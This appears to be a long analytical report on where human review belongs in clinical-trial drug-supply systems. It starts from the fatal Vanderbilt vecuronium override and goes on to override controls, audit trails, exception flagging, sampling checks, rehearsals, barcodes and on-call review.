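The best-documented fatal override happened in ordinary hospital care. On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old patient waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked for something for her anxiety, and a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. The order went into the system at 2:47 pm and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which combines federal inspectors' findings with the hospital's response.

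The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was using an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally gives nurses only the drugs that a pharmacist has approved for the patient. She typed "VE" to find Versed, but got no result because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which gives access to a much larger range of drugs for emergencies, and typed "VE" again. The cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

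Vaught took out the paralyzing drug at 2:59, ten minutes after the pharmacist had approved the sedative. A warning in a red box said that overrides were for urgent orders, and the cap of the vial read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She later told inspectors that she had been talking to a trainee and had read the mixing instructions on the vial without rechecking the name. The imaging area did not yet have barcode scanners for checking drugs. She injected the drug and left, and nobody monitored the patient's breathing. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29. The patient died the next day.

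Vaught had several chances to notice her error, as the prosecutor argued at her trial in 2022, but witnesses also described overrides as routine. A nurse educator testified that nurses commonly used them because of delays at the cabinets, according to the Advisory Board (2022). A former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, said that all the hospital's nurses were experiencing such delays in late 2017. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vaught had told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day and needed one even for a bag of fluids. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied this, and nobody has published a count of overrides.

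A slow cabinet does not explain this override, because the pharmacist had already approved the sedative. Routine overrides may still have contributed, because a nurse who overrides the cabinet for fluids has little reason to treat an override as a sign of danger and gets used to dismissing the cabinet's warnings.

The court convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and gross neglect. A state investigator testified that the health department believed the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", although the state did not penalise the hospital. It had not reported the error to regulators as the law required, and federal inspectors came only after an anonymous tip, ten months after the death.

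### Making the wrong override harder

In March 2018 the hospital took vecuronium off the list of drugs that staff could obtain by override. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because a delay in an emergency could do more harm, and promised to review the decision every year.

After the inspection, the hospital made a better change. According to the plan it gave the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, from 27 November 2018 staff using an override would find paralysing drugs only by typing "PARA", and the words "PARALYZING AGENT" would appear before each drug's name. This takes a doctor almost no extra time in an emergency and prevents someone looking for Versed from coming across a paralysing drug by accident. The hospital also introduced rules for monitoring patients after they receive high-risk drugs.

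Similar mix-ups happened outside Vanderbilt. KFF Health News found a report, made within weeks of Vaught's arrest, of another hospital employee confusing the same two drugs. In a 2019 case, a nurse took the painkiller ketorolac instead of the anaesthetic ketamine after typing only three letters, one too few to tell the names apart.

Since 2019 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has recommended typing at least five letters of a drug's name during an override, according to ECRI's *Call to Action*. Two large cabinet makers now offer this feature, but hospitals have to switch it on, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*. The rule may cause problems, for example if someone misspells a drug's name in an emergency. The institute advises hospitals to work through possible failures before adopting it, according to AHRQ PSNet's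 *Challenges with requiring five characters during ADC drug searches via override* (2021).

### Which overrides can one person make alone?

AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from an American association of operating-room nurses, would confine cabinet overrides to cases where even a short delay would put the patient at risk. The same test works for trials, with one addition: it also matters whether anyone can reverse the action. A person who quarantines a good kit can release it an hour later, but can't take back a dose. Applied to the interventions in a trial, this suggests the following rules:

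| Intervention | Who should act | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency unblinding | Investigator, at once | Review of the reason afterwards |
| Stopping a treatment or quarantining a kit | Anyone responsible for it, at once | Review before restarting or releasing |
| Manual assignment during an outage | Site and help desk, if the dose can't wait | Second person reads back the kit number; someone enters it before normal assignment resumes |
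| Release from quarantine | Authorised user | Second person compares the kit numbers with the written decision first |
| Marking a kit as not dispensed | Site user, after the study team identifies the kit | Second person confirms that the kit is still at the site |
| Changing the original assignment | Nobody | Staff add a note about the error |

The hardest case is when a patient is waiting in the clinic and the only kit at the site is quarantined. The pressure to skip the second check is greatest then, and the patient is also most likely to use the kit within minutes. A sponsor can prepare by having a second person on call to do the check.

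An IRT's audit trail will supply much of the record of an override. The European Medicines Agency expects it to show the old and new values, who made the change and in what role, when and, where applicable, why. Ordinary users should not be able to switch it off. For an override, the record should also include:

- who checked or authorised the action
- the time of the action as well as the time of entry, which may be hours apart after an outage
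- what the patient actually received, and how much

The Vanderbilt case shows why the last item matters. The cabinet logged the withdrawal of vecuronium to the minute, but nobody entered the injection in the patient's record. The hospital kept the vial and two syringes of clear liquid, both labelled as saline, but inspectors could not use them to determine how much of the drug the patient had received.

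In a blinded trial, the explanation for a correction can reveal the treatment. Site staff who read a note such as "removed the extra 2.5 mg kit" would learn that the patient is on the active drug, so only unblinded users should be able to read such notes.

The agency also expects sponsors to review audit trails during the trial, concentrating on critical data. This review should include a count of overrides by site. A site that assigns kits by hand every week probably has a poor connection or a badly designed process, and fixing that will do more good than reminding staff to be careful.

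## Which decisions need a person every time?

A person should approve every batch, every change to the reference data, every new expiry date, and the release of any delivery that froze or has a gap in its temperature record. Staff should also check each kit as they hand it over, and a doctor has to decide whether to unblind a patient. For kit assignment, routine resupply and deliveries with good temperature data, people do more good by approving the rules beforehand and letting the software apply them. The law settles few of these questions, guidance covers some others, and the rest depend on where a reviewer can help.

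### Five tests for placing a reviewer

Five questions help to decide whether a decision needs a person each time:

- How severe could the harm be? This includes how many patients it could reach, since a wrong dose table can affect everyone in a trial.
- Can someone undo the decision before the patient takes the drug? A supply manager can often send extra kits in time.
- Would anything later reveal the error? An empty shelf is obvious, while a patient on the wrong blinded treatment may look like any other patient.
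- Does the case fall within the rules that the sponsor tested? Stability studies at 25 °C are no guide to a kit that froze.
- Does the reviewer have information that the software lacks? A pharmacist can see a crushed box, and a nurse can read the scale while the patient is standing on it.

A decision needs a strong check if an error could cause severe, irreversible harm and would otherwise go unnoticed, but a person doesn't have to do the checking. A person helps mainly when the case is outside the tested rules or when they know something the software doesn't. A wrong kit assignment in a blinded trial can meet all three conditions for a strong check, but a site pharmacist who had to approve each assignment would see only a kit number, so they would approve a wrong kit as readily as the right one.

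A rough formula combines most of these considerations:

Net benefit of reviewing a case = *p* × *c* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the software's decision is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, and *H* is the harm prevented by catching one. The share of correct decisions the reviewer stops is *f*, and the harm done by stopping one is *D*. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time.

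Suppose the software has cleared a site's only suitable kit after an excursion. A spoiled dose would do ten times as much harm as a missed one. *D* is therefore 1, and *H* is 9 rather than 10 because a patient whose spoiled kit is caught still misses a dose. The reviewer catches half of the spoiled kits and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the good ones.

| Situation | Chance that the kit is spoiled | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
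|---|---|---|---|
| Excursion well within the limits | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.020 |
| Part of the temperature record missing | 1 in 10 | 0.45 | 0.018 |

The review does about four times as much harm as good when the record is full, but 25 times as much good as harm when the record has a gap. These ratios come from invented inputs, and nobody has measured *c* for trial supply. The result also depends on stock, because wrongly stopping a kit does almost no harm at a site with spares. But if *c* is zero, the review can't be worthwhile whatever the other figures are, and *c* is nearly zero for the pharmacist approving a blinded kit number.

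### The answer for each decision

The following table applies the tests to eleven decisions in a large trial. "Reasoning" in the last column means that no rule settles the question, so the answer is based only on the tests.

| Decision | Main consideration | What a person does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch certification | An error can reach every site, and blinding hides it there | Approves every batch | Law |
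| Change to reference data | A reviewer can compare the entry with its source | Approves every change | Guidance for kit data and dose tables; reasoning for temperature limits |
| Expiry extension | A wrong date can affect every kit in a batch | Approves every extension; a second person verifies the entry | Guidance |
| Routine resupply | A manager can usually correct an order in time | Approves the rule; handles exceptions | Reasoning |
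| Delivery with clean temperature data | A reviewer would see the same data as the software | Approves the rule | Reasoning |
| Excursion within known limits | The tested rule covers the case | Approves the limits; handles exceptions | Reasoning |
| Excursion with missing data or freezing | The case is outside the tested rule | Approves every release | Reasoning |
| Kit assignment | A reviewer can't see the contents, and choosing could bias the trial | Approves the rule | Guidance on validation; reasoning against case-by-case approval |
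| Dose calculation | The software can't tell that a plausible weight is wrong | Approves the dose table; confirms the weight every time | Guidance for the table; reasoning for the weight |
| Physical hand-over | Staff can see both the pack and the patient | Checks every kit | US law and guidance on who is responsible; reasoning for the check |
| Emergency unblinding | The doctor knows how ill the patient is | Decides every case | Guidance |

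Batch certification is the clearest case because the law requires a person to decide and the tests support that requirement. Regulators also enforce it. In its letter to Purolea, FDA cited the company's quality unit for failing to ensure that someone reviewed the batch records before release.

Loading the first kit list should count as a change to reference data. In the NIRVANA trial, comparing the randomisation key with the manufacturer's packing slip could have revealed the reversed code before the first patient enrolled. The reviewer has to be unblinded, so there is good reason to do the check centrally and early. Expiry extensions need the same care. The sponsor remains responsible for the expiry date whether or not it appears on the label, according to *How to handle Expiry Dates under the CTR*.

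A delivery should count as clean only if the temperature record covers the whole journey. The Beijing hospital's list of failures includes a pharmacist not noticing that the record is shorter than the transit time on the courier's bill. Zhang and colleagues gave this failure a risk score of 24 and recommend that two people verify each delivery. The IRT may not have the transit time that the pharmacist can read on the bill. A sponsor could send the courier's times to the IRT and have it block any delivery with a gap in its temperature record, and then nobody would need to approve the others.

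It is less certain whether excursions within known limits need a person's decision every time. If software relies on mean kinetic temperature, USP's chapter leaves the final decision to the manufacturer, but a manufacturer that approves a written limit for its product has arguably made that decision in advance. This argument is weaker for repeated excursions because USP says the manufacturer should evaluate them. They should go to a person unless the manufacturer has approved a total allowance.

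When data are missing, a reviewer is useful only if they can find more information, for instance from a second logger or the records of the refrigerator where the box was stored. Otherwise they are guessing, and the kits should normally stay blocked. The software can reject frozen kits by itself if studies have shown that a single freeze ruins the product. Blocking a kit is easy to reverse, so only the release needs approval.

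A doctor's judgement about treatment should come before randomisation, when it can't bias the groups. If the doctor decides that a patient does not qualify or could not safely take one of the treatments, the patient doesn't enter the trial.

For doses, Zhang and colleagues suggest that pharmacists prepare a dosing plan for each patient at enrolment, so that they can verify prescriptions quickly and accurately. The pharmacist can do this when nobody is waiting for a kit. If the plan gives 150 mg and the IRT assigns 200 mg because a nurse typed the weight in pounds, the difference will be obvious. The check works only if the pharmacist took the weight from an independent reading. In a blinded trial, the plan must also look the same whichever treatment the patient receives.

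At hand-over, the staff member compares the kit number with the assignment and confirms the patient's identity. Zhang and colleagues also want staff to write the participant's number, abbreviated name, visit and date on the pack. They acknowledge that labelling and scanning add a lot of work. But hand-over is the last chance to notice that the box belongs to another patient.

The answers would be different in a small early trial that gives each new group of patients a higher dose than the last. There are few dosing decisions, each one goes beyond previous experience, and little is known about the drug's harms. A person should approve every dose in such a trial, even if the software calculates it correctly.

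### Why approving a rule is often worth more

Suppose stability studies show that a refrigerated drug can spend 12 hours at up to 25 °C, but someone enters 24 hours in the IRT. If a delivery spends 18 hours at 20 °C, a reviewer who checks it against the IRT limit will wrongly release it and any later delivery like it. Someone who checks the limit against the stability report before the trial opens can prevent the error in every delivery.

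Reviewing the rule is also easier to do well. The reviewer can consult unblinded documents, try values on either side of a boundary and ask the manufacturer a question without keeping a patient waiting. They can also look at many results together, which is what exposed the faulty risk ratings in Sachin Bhandari's case in Pharmaceutical Online. In the TANDEM trial, a simulated run of several hundred assignments might have revealed the 5 to 1 ratio before it affected any patients.

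The test should include the people who will handle the exceptions. Drapeau compares it to a media fill, in which operators run a sterile filling process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. A media fill tests the equipment and the operators together, so excellent equipment cannot make up for poor technique. A sponsor could send invented deliveries through its IRT, including one that froze and one with half its temperature record missing. The IRT should block both, and the person who receives the alert should know what to do.

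### Where approving the rule fails

An approved rule does not protect against a wrong input, such as a mistyped weight, so in the table above a person confirms the weight every time.

Conditions can also change after someone approves the rule. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic resupply can leave a site short when more patients enrol than the sponsor planned for. Suppose a supply manager sets a ceiling of 12 kits for a site with six expected patients, each of whom uses two kits between deliveries. If nine patients enrol, they need 18 kits, but the IRT keeps refilling the stock to 12, as approved, and the site is six kits short. Zhang and colleagues recommend that pharmacy staff ask about the ceiling at the start of the trial and ask the sponsor's monitor to have it changed when enrolment exceeds the plan. The sponsor could also have the IRT alert a supply manager when that happens.

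Under clause 10.1 of the draft Annex 22, written with PIC/S, a company should document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. This includes changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, such as a new design for a kit label that a camera reads. The clause covers trained models in manufacturing, but the same practice would suit a resupply formula or a temperature limit, since a new formulation of the drug can make either obsolete.

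A trained model is harder to approve than a written rule. A tester can try a dose table at its boundaries and read the rule for everything in between, but the approver of a trained model depends entirely on the test cases. Under the draft, these should cover the full range of the intended use, including rare variations. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, objected that this could mean testing every possible input, which is often not feasible. ISPE (2025) proposed covering the relevant common, rare and edge cases instead. That is more realistic, but it leaves more untested cases that could go wrong, so a sponsor should send more unusual cases to people when it uses a trained model than when it uses a written rule.

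Someone can also approve a rule without really examining it. The QP's declaration on an IRT that controls expiry dates in principle approves a whole arrangement in advance, and it goes into both the product specification file and the trial master file, according to the trade summary *New QP Declaration for managing Expiry Dates of IMPs*. But the QP may be relying on someone else's audit. The approval is worth much more if the QP has compared the system's rules with the protocol and seen the results of the boundary tests.

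### Should a person approve every output that affects a patient?

Some regulators and consultants want a person to approve everything a system produces, at least when the system uses AI. Industry bodies generally prefer a tested system that sends only unusual cases to people. The most relevant statements concern drug manufacturing and hospital pharmacy, so they apply to trial kits only by analogy.

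The strictest requirement is FDA's demand in the Purolea letter that a person clear every output from an AI agent. Taken literally, this would cover an agent's recommendation to release a batch. But the letter was about documents such as master production records, each of which can govern many batches. Reviewing them is much more like approving a rule than approving each kit. The letter therefore supports close review of the configuration an agent produces for an IRT more clearly than it supports approval of every assignment the IRT makes.

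Accountability is the other main argument for universal review. Drapeau writes that a company can divide work between a person and a model, but not the signature. He expects that if regulators ever allow generative AI in critical manufacturing, they will still require a qualified person at the decision point. In O'Connell's interview *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (2026), the consultant Brice Dreamer also holds that whoever signs a report is responsible for it.

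These arguments are strongest for language models, which a company cannot test as thoroughly as a dose table. They are also more convincing about who should answer for an error than about whether that person will catch it. Dreamer himself warns that users of a tool that works 99 per cent of the time can become too trusting to deal with the other 1 per cent. A sponsor could meet the demand for accountability by having a named person answer for the rule and its test results.

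Under clause 10.5 of the draft annex, a person may have to review every output of a lightly tested model. ISPE opposes this in its comments, arguing that such requirements could discourage the use of machine learning. It suggests that automated monitoring could instead flag anomalies to experts when results cross a set threshold, so that they review cases only when necessary. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, also prefers to judge each use by its risk. Its *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024) would take into account how much the AI controls and how much people take part in the decision.

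The draft of clause 10.5 and ISPE's proposed wording both make the amount of review depend on the process and the testing. The main difference is that the draft names review of every output as a possible result. The draft is right to keep that possibility open, because the clause applies only when the company has cut back on testing. A company can avoid much of this review by testing the model properly.

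A more serious weakness of exception handling is that some errors do not produce an exception. A temperature record that ends too early may look normal, and a reversed treatment code produces assignments that look normal. Someone has to anticipate such failures and build a check for each. Reviewing every decision would not necessarily catch these errors, since a reviewer who sees only the same temperature file would also miss the gap.

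Up to 73 per cent of hospitals use newer prescription-verification tools, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). These tools can automatically approve low-risk orders while still sending high-alert drugs to a pharmacist. Their wide use shows that pharmacies can sort decisions by severity, but not that the practice is safe. Sorting is harder in trials because the sponsor may not yet know which doses of a new drug are low-risk.

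In *ASHP statement on artificial intelligence in pharmacy* (Bastow, Greszler and colleagues, 2025), the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists puts more emphasis on who designs and tests the system. According to HCN's summary of the statement, pharmacists must lead the design and validation of AI tools, not just use what others have built. This fits well with approving rules in advance. But only 37 per cent of health systems say they are ready to validate AI tools, according to the same summary. A hospital or sponsor that cannot validate a tool has a weak case for letting it act without review.

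The industry bodies have the better argument that routine resupply, clean deliveries and excursions within known limits don't need a person every time, provided the sponsor has tested the rules and the list of exceptions. Those who want a person every time are right about expiry changes, incomplete temperature records and the hand-over to the patient, because a reviewer can bring in evidence the software lacks. Requiring a person to sign off on each kit assignment would add very little protection.

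Regulators are unlikely to specify every decision that needs a person. At a February 2026 meeting with industry, they took no position on requests for more flexibility and said that very detailed rules on AI may not be feasible because so much depends on context. According to EMA's notes of the meeting, sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for compliant practices. A sponsor that lets software release deliveries should therefore be ready to show during an inspection who approved the limits, what evidence they used and which cases still go to a person.

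## How can review catch errors without undoing the time saved?

Reviewers can catch more errors in less time if software sends them the cases most likely to be wrong and lets the others through. This works only if the software picks out most of the errors, and several studies of such systems did not measure whether it did. Other checks, such as a rehearsal before the first patient or a comparison of each kit with its assignment record, take little effort and don't depend on which cases the software selects. Most of the measured results come from hospitals, not clinical trials.

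American pharmacists spend 30 to 48 per cent of their working time verifying and dispensing medicines, according to figures that Tsai and colleagues cite. At average pay, this time costs roughly $39,000 to $62,000 per pharmacist each year.

### A worked example

Suppose a sponsor's software makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 5 of them wrong. The sponsor can have people check every decision quickly, or have the software flag 5 per cent of them for a slower check.

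| | Check everything | Check flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 500 |
| Time per case | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time | 500 hours | 83 hours |
| Errors among those cases | 5 | 4 |
| Share of them that reviewers catch | 60% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 3 | 3.6 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases takes a sixth of the time and catches slightly more errors. Reviewers do better partly because they have more time for each case. They also encounter an error once in 125 cases instead of once in 2,000, which makes it easier to stay alert.

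The example assumes that the flags contain 80 per cent of the errors. If *s* is the share they contain, reviewers catch:

5 × *s* × 0.9 errors a month

When *s* is two thirds, this equals the 3 errors caught by checking everything. If the flags contain only half of the errors, reviewers catch 2.25. The sponsor still saves 417 hours a month but misses 0.75 more errors on average. That may be a poor trade for doses but a reasonable one for resupply orders, which a manager can usually correct.

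The saving also depends on how many decisions the software flags. If it flagged 30 per cent, reviewing those cases at 10 minutes each would take 500 hours, the same as checking everything.

### Do the flags contain the errors?

One of the few studies to test this, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026), examined prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The software combined written rules on doses and drug interactions with a model trained on pharmacists' past interventions, and it flagged a prescription if either part detected a problem. At three South Korean hospitals, at least two pharmacists then reviewed every prescription, including those the software had not flagged.

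Of 1,880 prescriptions, 120 needed a pharmacist to intervene, and the software had flagged all of them. This detection rate is well above two thirds, but each test period lasted only one to five days. At the hospital that developed the system, the rate is based on only 12 errors, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 73.5 per cent. The study also used the pharmacists' judgement as the standard, so an error they all overlooked would not count as a miss by the software.

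The software achieved this by flagging 28 per cent of prescriptions overall, with a range of 19 to 32 per cent depending on the hospital and period. In the worked example, reviewing 28 per cent of decisions would take about 460 hours and remove nearly all of the saving. A well-tested IRT should need fewer flags, because about 6 per cent of these prescriptions needed intervention, compared with 0.05 per cent of decisions in the example.

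Review software at a Shanghai hospital checked about 2.6 million prescriptions against written rules in 2024 and flagged 4.84 per cent, but for months it missed a common overdose of a steroid nasal spray (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*). Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray in each nostril, but the prescribing system filled in "2" by default, meaning two sprays in each nostril. The review software treated the "2" as the total for both nostrils, which is the correct dose for a child, and passed the prescription.

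The software had been flagging two to four wrong doses of this spray a month. Pharmacists found and corrected the faulty rule in April, and in May the software flagged 3,022. If doctors prescribed the spray in much the same way before the correction, the software had been catching only about one in a thousand of these overdoses. Tang and colleagues could not assess the prescriptions that the software passed, so other errors of this kind may remain.

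The same thing could happen in a trial if the IRT stores a dose per tablet and the checking software reads it as a dose per day. Each system would work as designed, and neither would flag the error.

Medical laboratories have used exception handling for years, but they too find it hard to measure how many errors it misses. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (2021) describes a laboratory system with 25,487 rules that issues about 80,000 reports a day automatically. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (2019), software released normal blood-clotting results and held abnormal ones for a person to review. Results came back faster, but the researchers found the system's error rate hard to assess. They inferred that it was safe because patients and clinicians had reported no obvious mistakes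 for nearly two years. A sponsor can't make that inference in a blinded trial, where patients and clinicians have little chance of noticing a wrong kit.

Research on trained models has a similar gap. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found none set in clinical trials. Some of the models looked for unusual prescriptions without training on labelled errors. Often more than three quarters of their warnings were justified, but the studies did not systematically measure what share of all errors the models found. A high proportion of justified warnings means that reviewers waste little time on false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the flags include two thirds of the errors.

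Staff may also treat a decision as confirmed correct because the software did not flag it. The editorial *When Silence Signals Safety* (2026) warns of this risk with prescriptions. An IRT could reduce it by marking unflagged cases "not reviewed" instead of showing a green tick.

### Checking a sample

A sponsor can look for unflagged errors by checking a sample of all decisions. Yelland and colleagues recommend comparing the first 20 or so assignments in a trial with the randomisation list, so that the team can correct a fault before it affects many patients. An independent statistician who is allowed to see the treatments can do this without unblinding anyone else. At three minutes each, 20 comparisons take an hour.

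If a fault affects a share *q* of assignments at random, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of assignments affected | Chance of finding one in 20 | Chance of finding one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 14% |

Checking 20 assignments is therefore very likely to catch a fault that affects a quarter of patients, but unlikely to catch one that affects 1 in 100. A clean sample of 300 would provide almost no evidence about errors as rare as those in the worked example (last row), so sampling can't replace the flags.

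Sampling can reveal a widespread fault that the flags miss. The spray overdoses that the Shanghai software flagged in May made up roughly 1.4 per cent of a typical month's prescriptions. A random sample of 300 prescriptions would have had about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these overdoses. To recognise it, the checker would still have had to ask how many sprays the child was getting in each nostril.

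The table also applies only to faults present from the start. In the TANDEM trial, the error began after 69 assignments, so checking the first 20 would have missed it. Yelland and colleagues recommend repeating the check periodically. Minimisation has no fixed list to compare assignments with, so they suggest monitoring the balance between groups and using simulations to judge whether an imbalance is plausible.

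### A rehearsal before the first patient

Comparing assignments with the list cannot reveal that the list itself is wrong, as in the NIRVANA trial. A rehearsal can, if the people taking part see the codes and the real packs. A useful rehearsal for a drug trial would go through these steps:

1. The team registers an invented patient in the IRT, using a test randomisation list so that it doesn't use up or reveal a real assignment.
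2. The IRT assigns a kit, and an unblinded pharmacist fetches it.
3. Someone compares the kit number and treatment with the manufacturer's packing record, not with the sponsor's copy of the list.
4. The pharmacist records the hand-over, and the team checks that the IRT has the right patient, dose and kit.
5. The team repeats this for each treatment, each form of the drug and any weight on the boundary between two doses.

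Yelland and colleagues also recommend that a second programmer review the code of an adaptive scheme, and that the team repeat the test assignments after any change. Hamidi and colleagues propose that the whole trial team and an official from the institution review the rehearsal. They doubt that teams short of time and money will hold a rehearsal voluntarily, so the sponsor or institution would probably have to require it. If ten people spend four hours each on the rehearsal, it takes 40 hours once, less than a tenth of the time that checking everything takes each month in the worked example.

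The anticoagulant study provides some quantitative support for testing in advance. During the pilot, pharmacists judged 583 of 667 alerts (87 per cent) technically correct. They found the software was retrieving outdated laboratory results and miscalculating how long treatment had lasted. The team revised nine rules and added six, and in the next test at the same hospital, all 88 alerts were correct.

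When Jeong and colleagues first tested the finished system at another hospital, only 109 of 117 alerts were correct. A sponsor that connects an IRT to a new depot or temperature system should therefore test that connection too, even if the software has worked well elsewhere.

### Showing the evidence before the recommendation

Reviewers are more likely to check independently if they see the evidence before the software's recommendation. For a delivery that got too warm, the screen could show the temperature record and the product's limits, and ask the reviewer to enter the total time outside the range and note any gaps in the record. It would then show whether the software recommends release. This order is meant to reduce automation bias. If it adds a minute to each of 500 cases a month, reviewers would spend about eight more hours a month on review.

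The University of Michigan's 2026 pill experiment similarly delayed the model's advice to some pharmacists, but it measured their trust, not whether the delay helped them catch more wrong drugs. A sponsor that adopts this design should test it with its own reviewers.

The order matters less if the reviewer's entry has no effect. If the reviewer enters 14 hours and the software calculates 9, the IRT should keep the kits blocked until someone explains the difference.

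### Independent data for an unblinded reviewer

A blinded reviewer cannot see some errors. A trial can give an unblinded person data from outside the assignment system, as a British trial of lithium did for safety reasons. Al-Chalabi, Shaw and colleagues (2011), in *Protocol for a double-blind randomised placebo-controlled trial of lithium carbonate*, planned to treat 220 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Lithium's effective dose is fairly close to its toxic dose, so someone had to monitor the level in patients' blood.

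Each patient had a treating physician who did not know whether the patient was on lithium or placebo, and a separate "lithium physician" who did. The lithium physician read the blood results and changed the dose to keep the lithium level between 0.4 and 0.8 millimoles per litre. The lithium physician also made sham dose changes for patients on placebo, so that dose changes would not reveal who was on lithium. A separate database held the lithium monitoring data.

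These blood tests could also serve as a check on the kits, although the protocol does not present them as one. The first test after treatment began was due on day 7, so lithium in the blood of a patient assigned to placebo would suggest a wrong kit within days. The NIRVANA team took about six months to find its reversed code. Finding no lithium in a patient assigned to it is weaker evidence of a wrong kit, because the patient may not have taken the tablets. Several such results in a row would be hard to explain that way.

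This arrangement needs a substance that a laboratory can measure and a person at each site who can keep treatment assignments secret. In the lithium trial, the unblinded physicians worked in the same units as the blinded ones, for practical reasons. Under the protocol, patients and physicians were also to guess the treatment. If many more than half guess correctly, the blinding may be compromised, although side effects can also reveal the treatment. The protocol describes the plan, so it doesn't show how many errors the trial's physicians caught.

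Sponsors can apply the idea of sham changes to kit reviews. If an unblinded reviewer contacts sites only about patients on the active drug, site staff will soon learn that a query means the patient is on the active drug. Sending some routine queries about placebo patients hides the pattern, but it gives sites extra work.

More than one unblinded person needs access to the key. Yelland and colleagues know of a trial that used treatment codes such as A and B. The record of what the codes meant was lost as staff and systems changed, so nobody could unblind the trial with confidence. They recommend that several people independent of the trial have access to the list and the key, and pass them on when someone leaves.

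### Matching the kit to the assignment record

Scanning a barcode or comparing two pieces of paper can prevent staff from handing over the wrong box. In the lithium trial, the randomisation system emailed the kit number to the site's pharmacist and others, and staff attached the printed email to the prescription and compared the two when dispensing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pharmacists mark in advance which trials need a randomisation form at each dispensing, since a pharmacist who doesn't expect a form won't notice that it is missing.

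The evidence for barcodes is less clear than their popularity suggests. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, followed reported dispensing errors at a large Taiwanese hospital that added three technologies one after another:

| Period | Technology added | Reported errors per million orders |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2017 | None | 63 |
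| December 2017 to June 2018 | Automated cabinets | 38 |
| July 2018 to October 2020 | Barcode scanning | 35 |
| November 2020 to December 2023 | Guiding lights and locking drawers | 14 |

The small fall after barcodes arrived could easily be due to chance. Reports of medicines for the wrong patient rose at that stage, from 3.1 to 3.4 per million. The larger fall came with locked drawers, where scanning the label opens only the drawer with the right drug. This makes it hard to pick up the wrong drug, while a barcode check usually happens after someone has picked it up.

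These figures need some caution because the hospital had no comparison group and counted errors that staff reported. At least 97 per cent of these were situations that could have led to an error. A change in reporting habits could therefore look like a change in safety. The cabinets may also have already prevented many of the errors that barcodes would have caught.

Kits from the same trial look alike, so a locking drawer would help only if it held a single kit. For most sites, it is cheaper to scan the kit number and check it against the IRT's assignment. The scanner should require a separate scan for every kit, so that nobody can scan one box twice and hand over two.

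Scanning can also save time. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital said it could replace a colleague's manual double check. But false warnings use up some of that time. *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System* (2025) notes that systems that check barcodes and weigh drugs sometimes give a warning when the drug and quantity are correct.

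### Power to stop a decision

A reviewer who spots an error also needs the power to act on it. The Shanghai hospital had three levels of response to a flag, and they led to very different results:

- A reminder told the doctor about the problem but let the prescription go ahead. The hospital stopped 1 per cent of these prescriptions.
- A warning required the doctor to revise the prescription or give a reason. The hospital stopped 54 per cent.
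- A mandatory flag blocked the prescription until the doctor revised it. The hospital stopped 97 per cent.

Some of this difference arises because the hospital had downgraded less serious problems to reminders. Pharmacists disapproved 220 prescriptions that doctors had defended. The doctors rejected the objection in 60 cases, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. Some of the doctors may have been right, but in effect the pharmacists could only advise them.

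A reviewer of trial deliveries should be able to keep a kit blocked until someone with the right expertise has answered their objection. The sponsor should also name in advance a person with authority to stop the whole system when an error may affect many patients, and write down what triggers a stop, such as one confirmed case of a kit with the wrong contents. Stopping new randomisations is usually safe, but stopping all dispensing may not be, because patients already in the trial could miss doses. The plan should therefore say how an unblinded pharmacist will verify and release their kits by hand.

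### Nights and weekends

In the worked example, flagged cases need 83 hours of review a month, about half of one person's working time. But a trial with sites on several continents may need a decision during any of the roughly 730 hours in a month. Paying someone to wait through every night would cost far more than the review, so most sponsors would do better to have a reviewer on call.

The system's default when nobody answers matters more than who is on the rota. At the Shanghai hospital, a prescription at the warning level went ahead if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. About a fifth of the 1,384 cases sent to pharmacists timed out. When no pharmacist was online, the doctor only had to give a reason. The hospital issues about 7,000 prescriptions a day and can't keep every patient waiting, but this default makes prescriptions most likely to go unreviewed when pharmacists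 are busiest.

A blocked trial kit should stay blocked if no one responds. Most deliveries can wait until morning, so the person on call needs to handle only those for patients due a dose before then. The IRT can identify these from the visit schedule and send the rest to the daytime queue.

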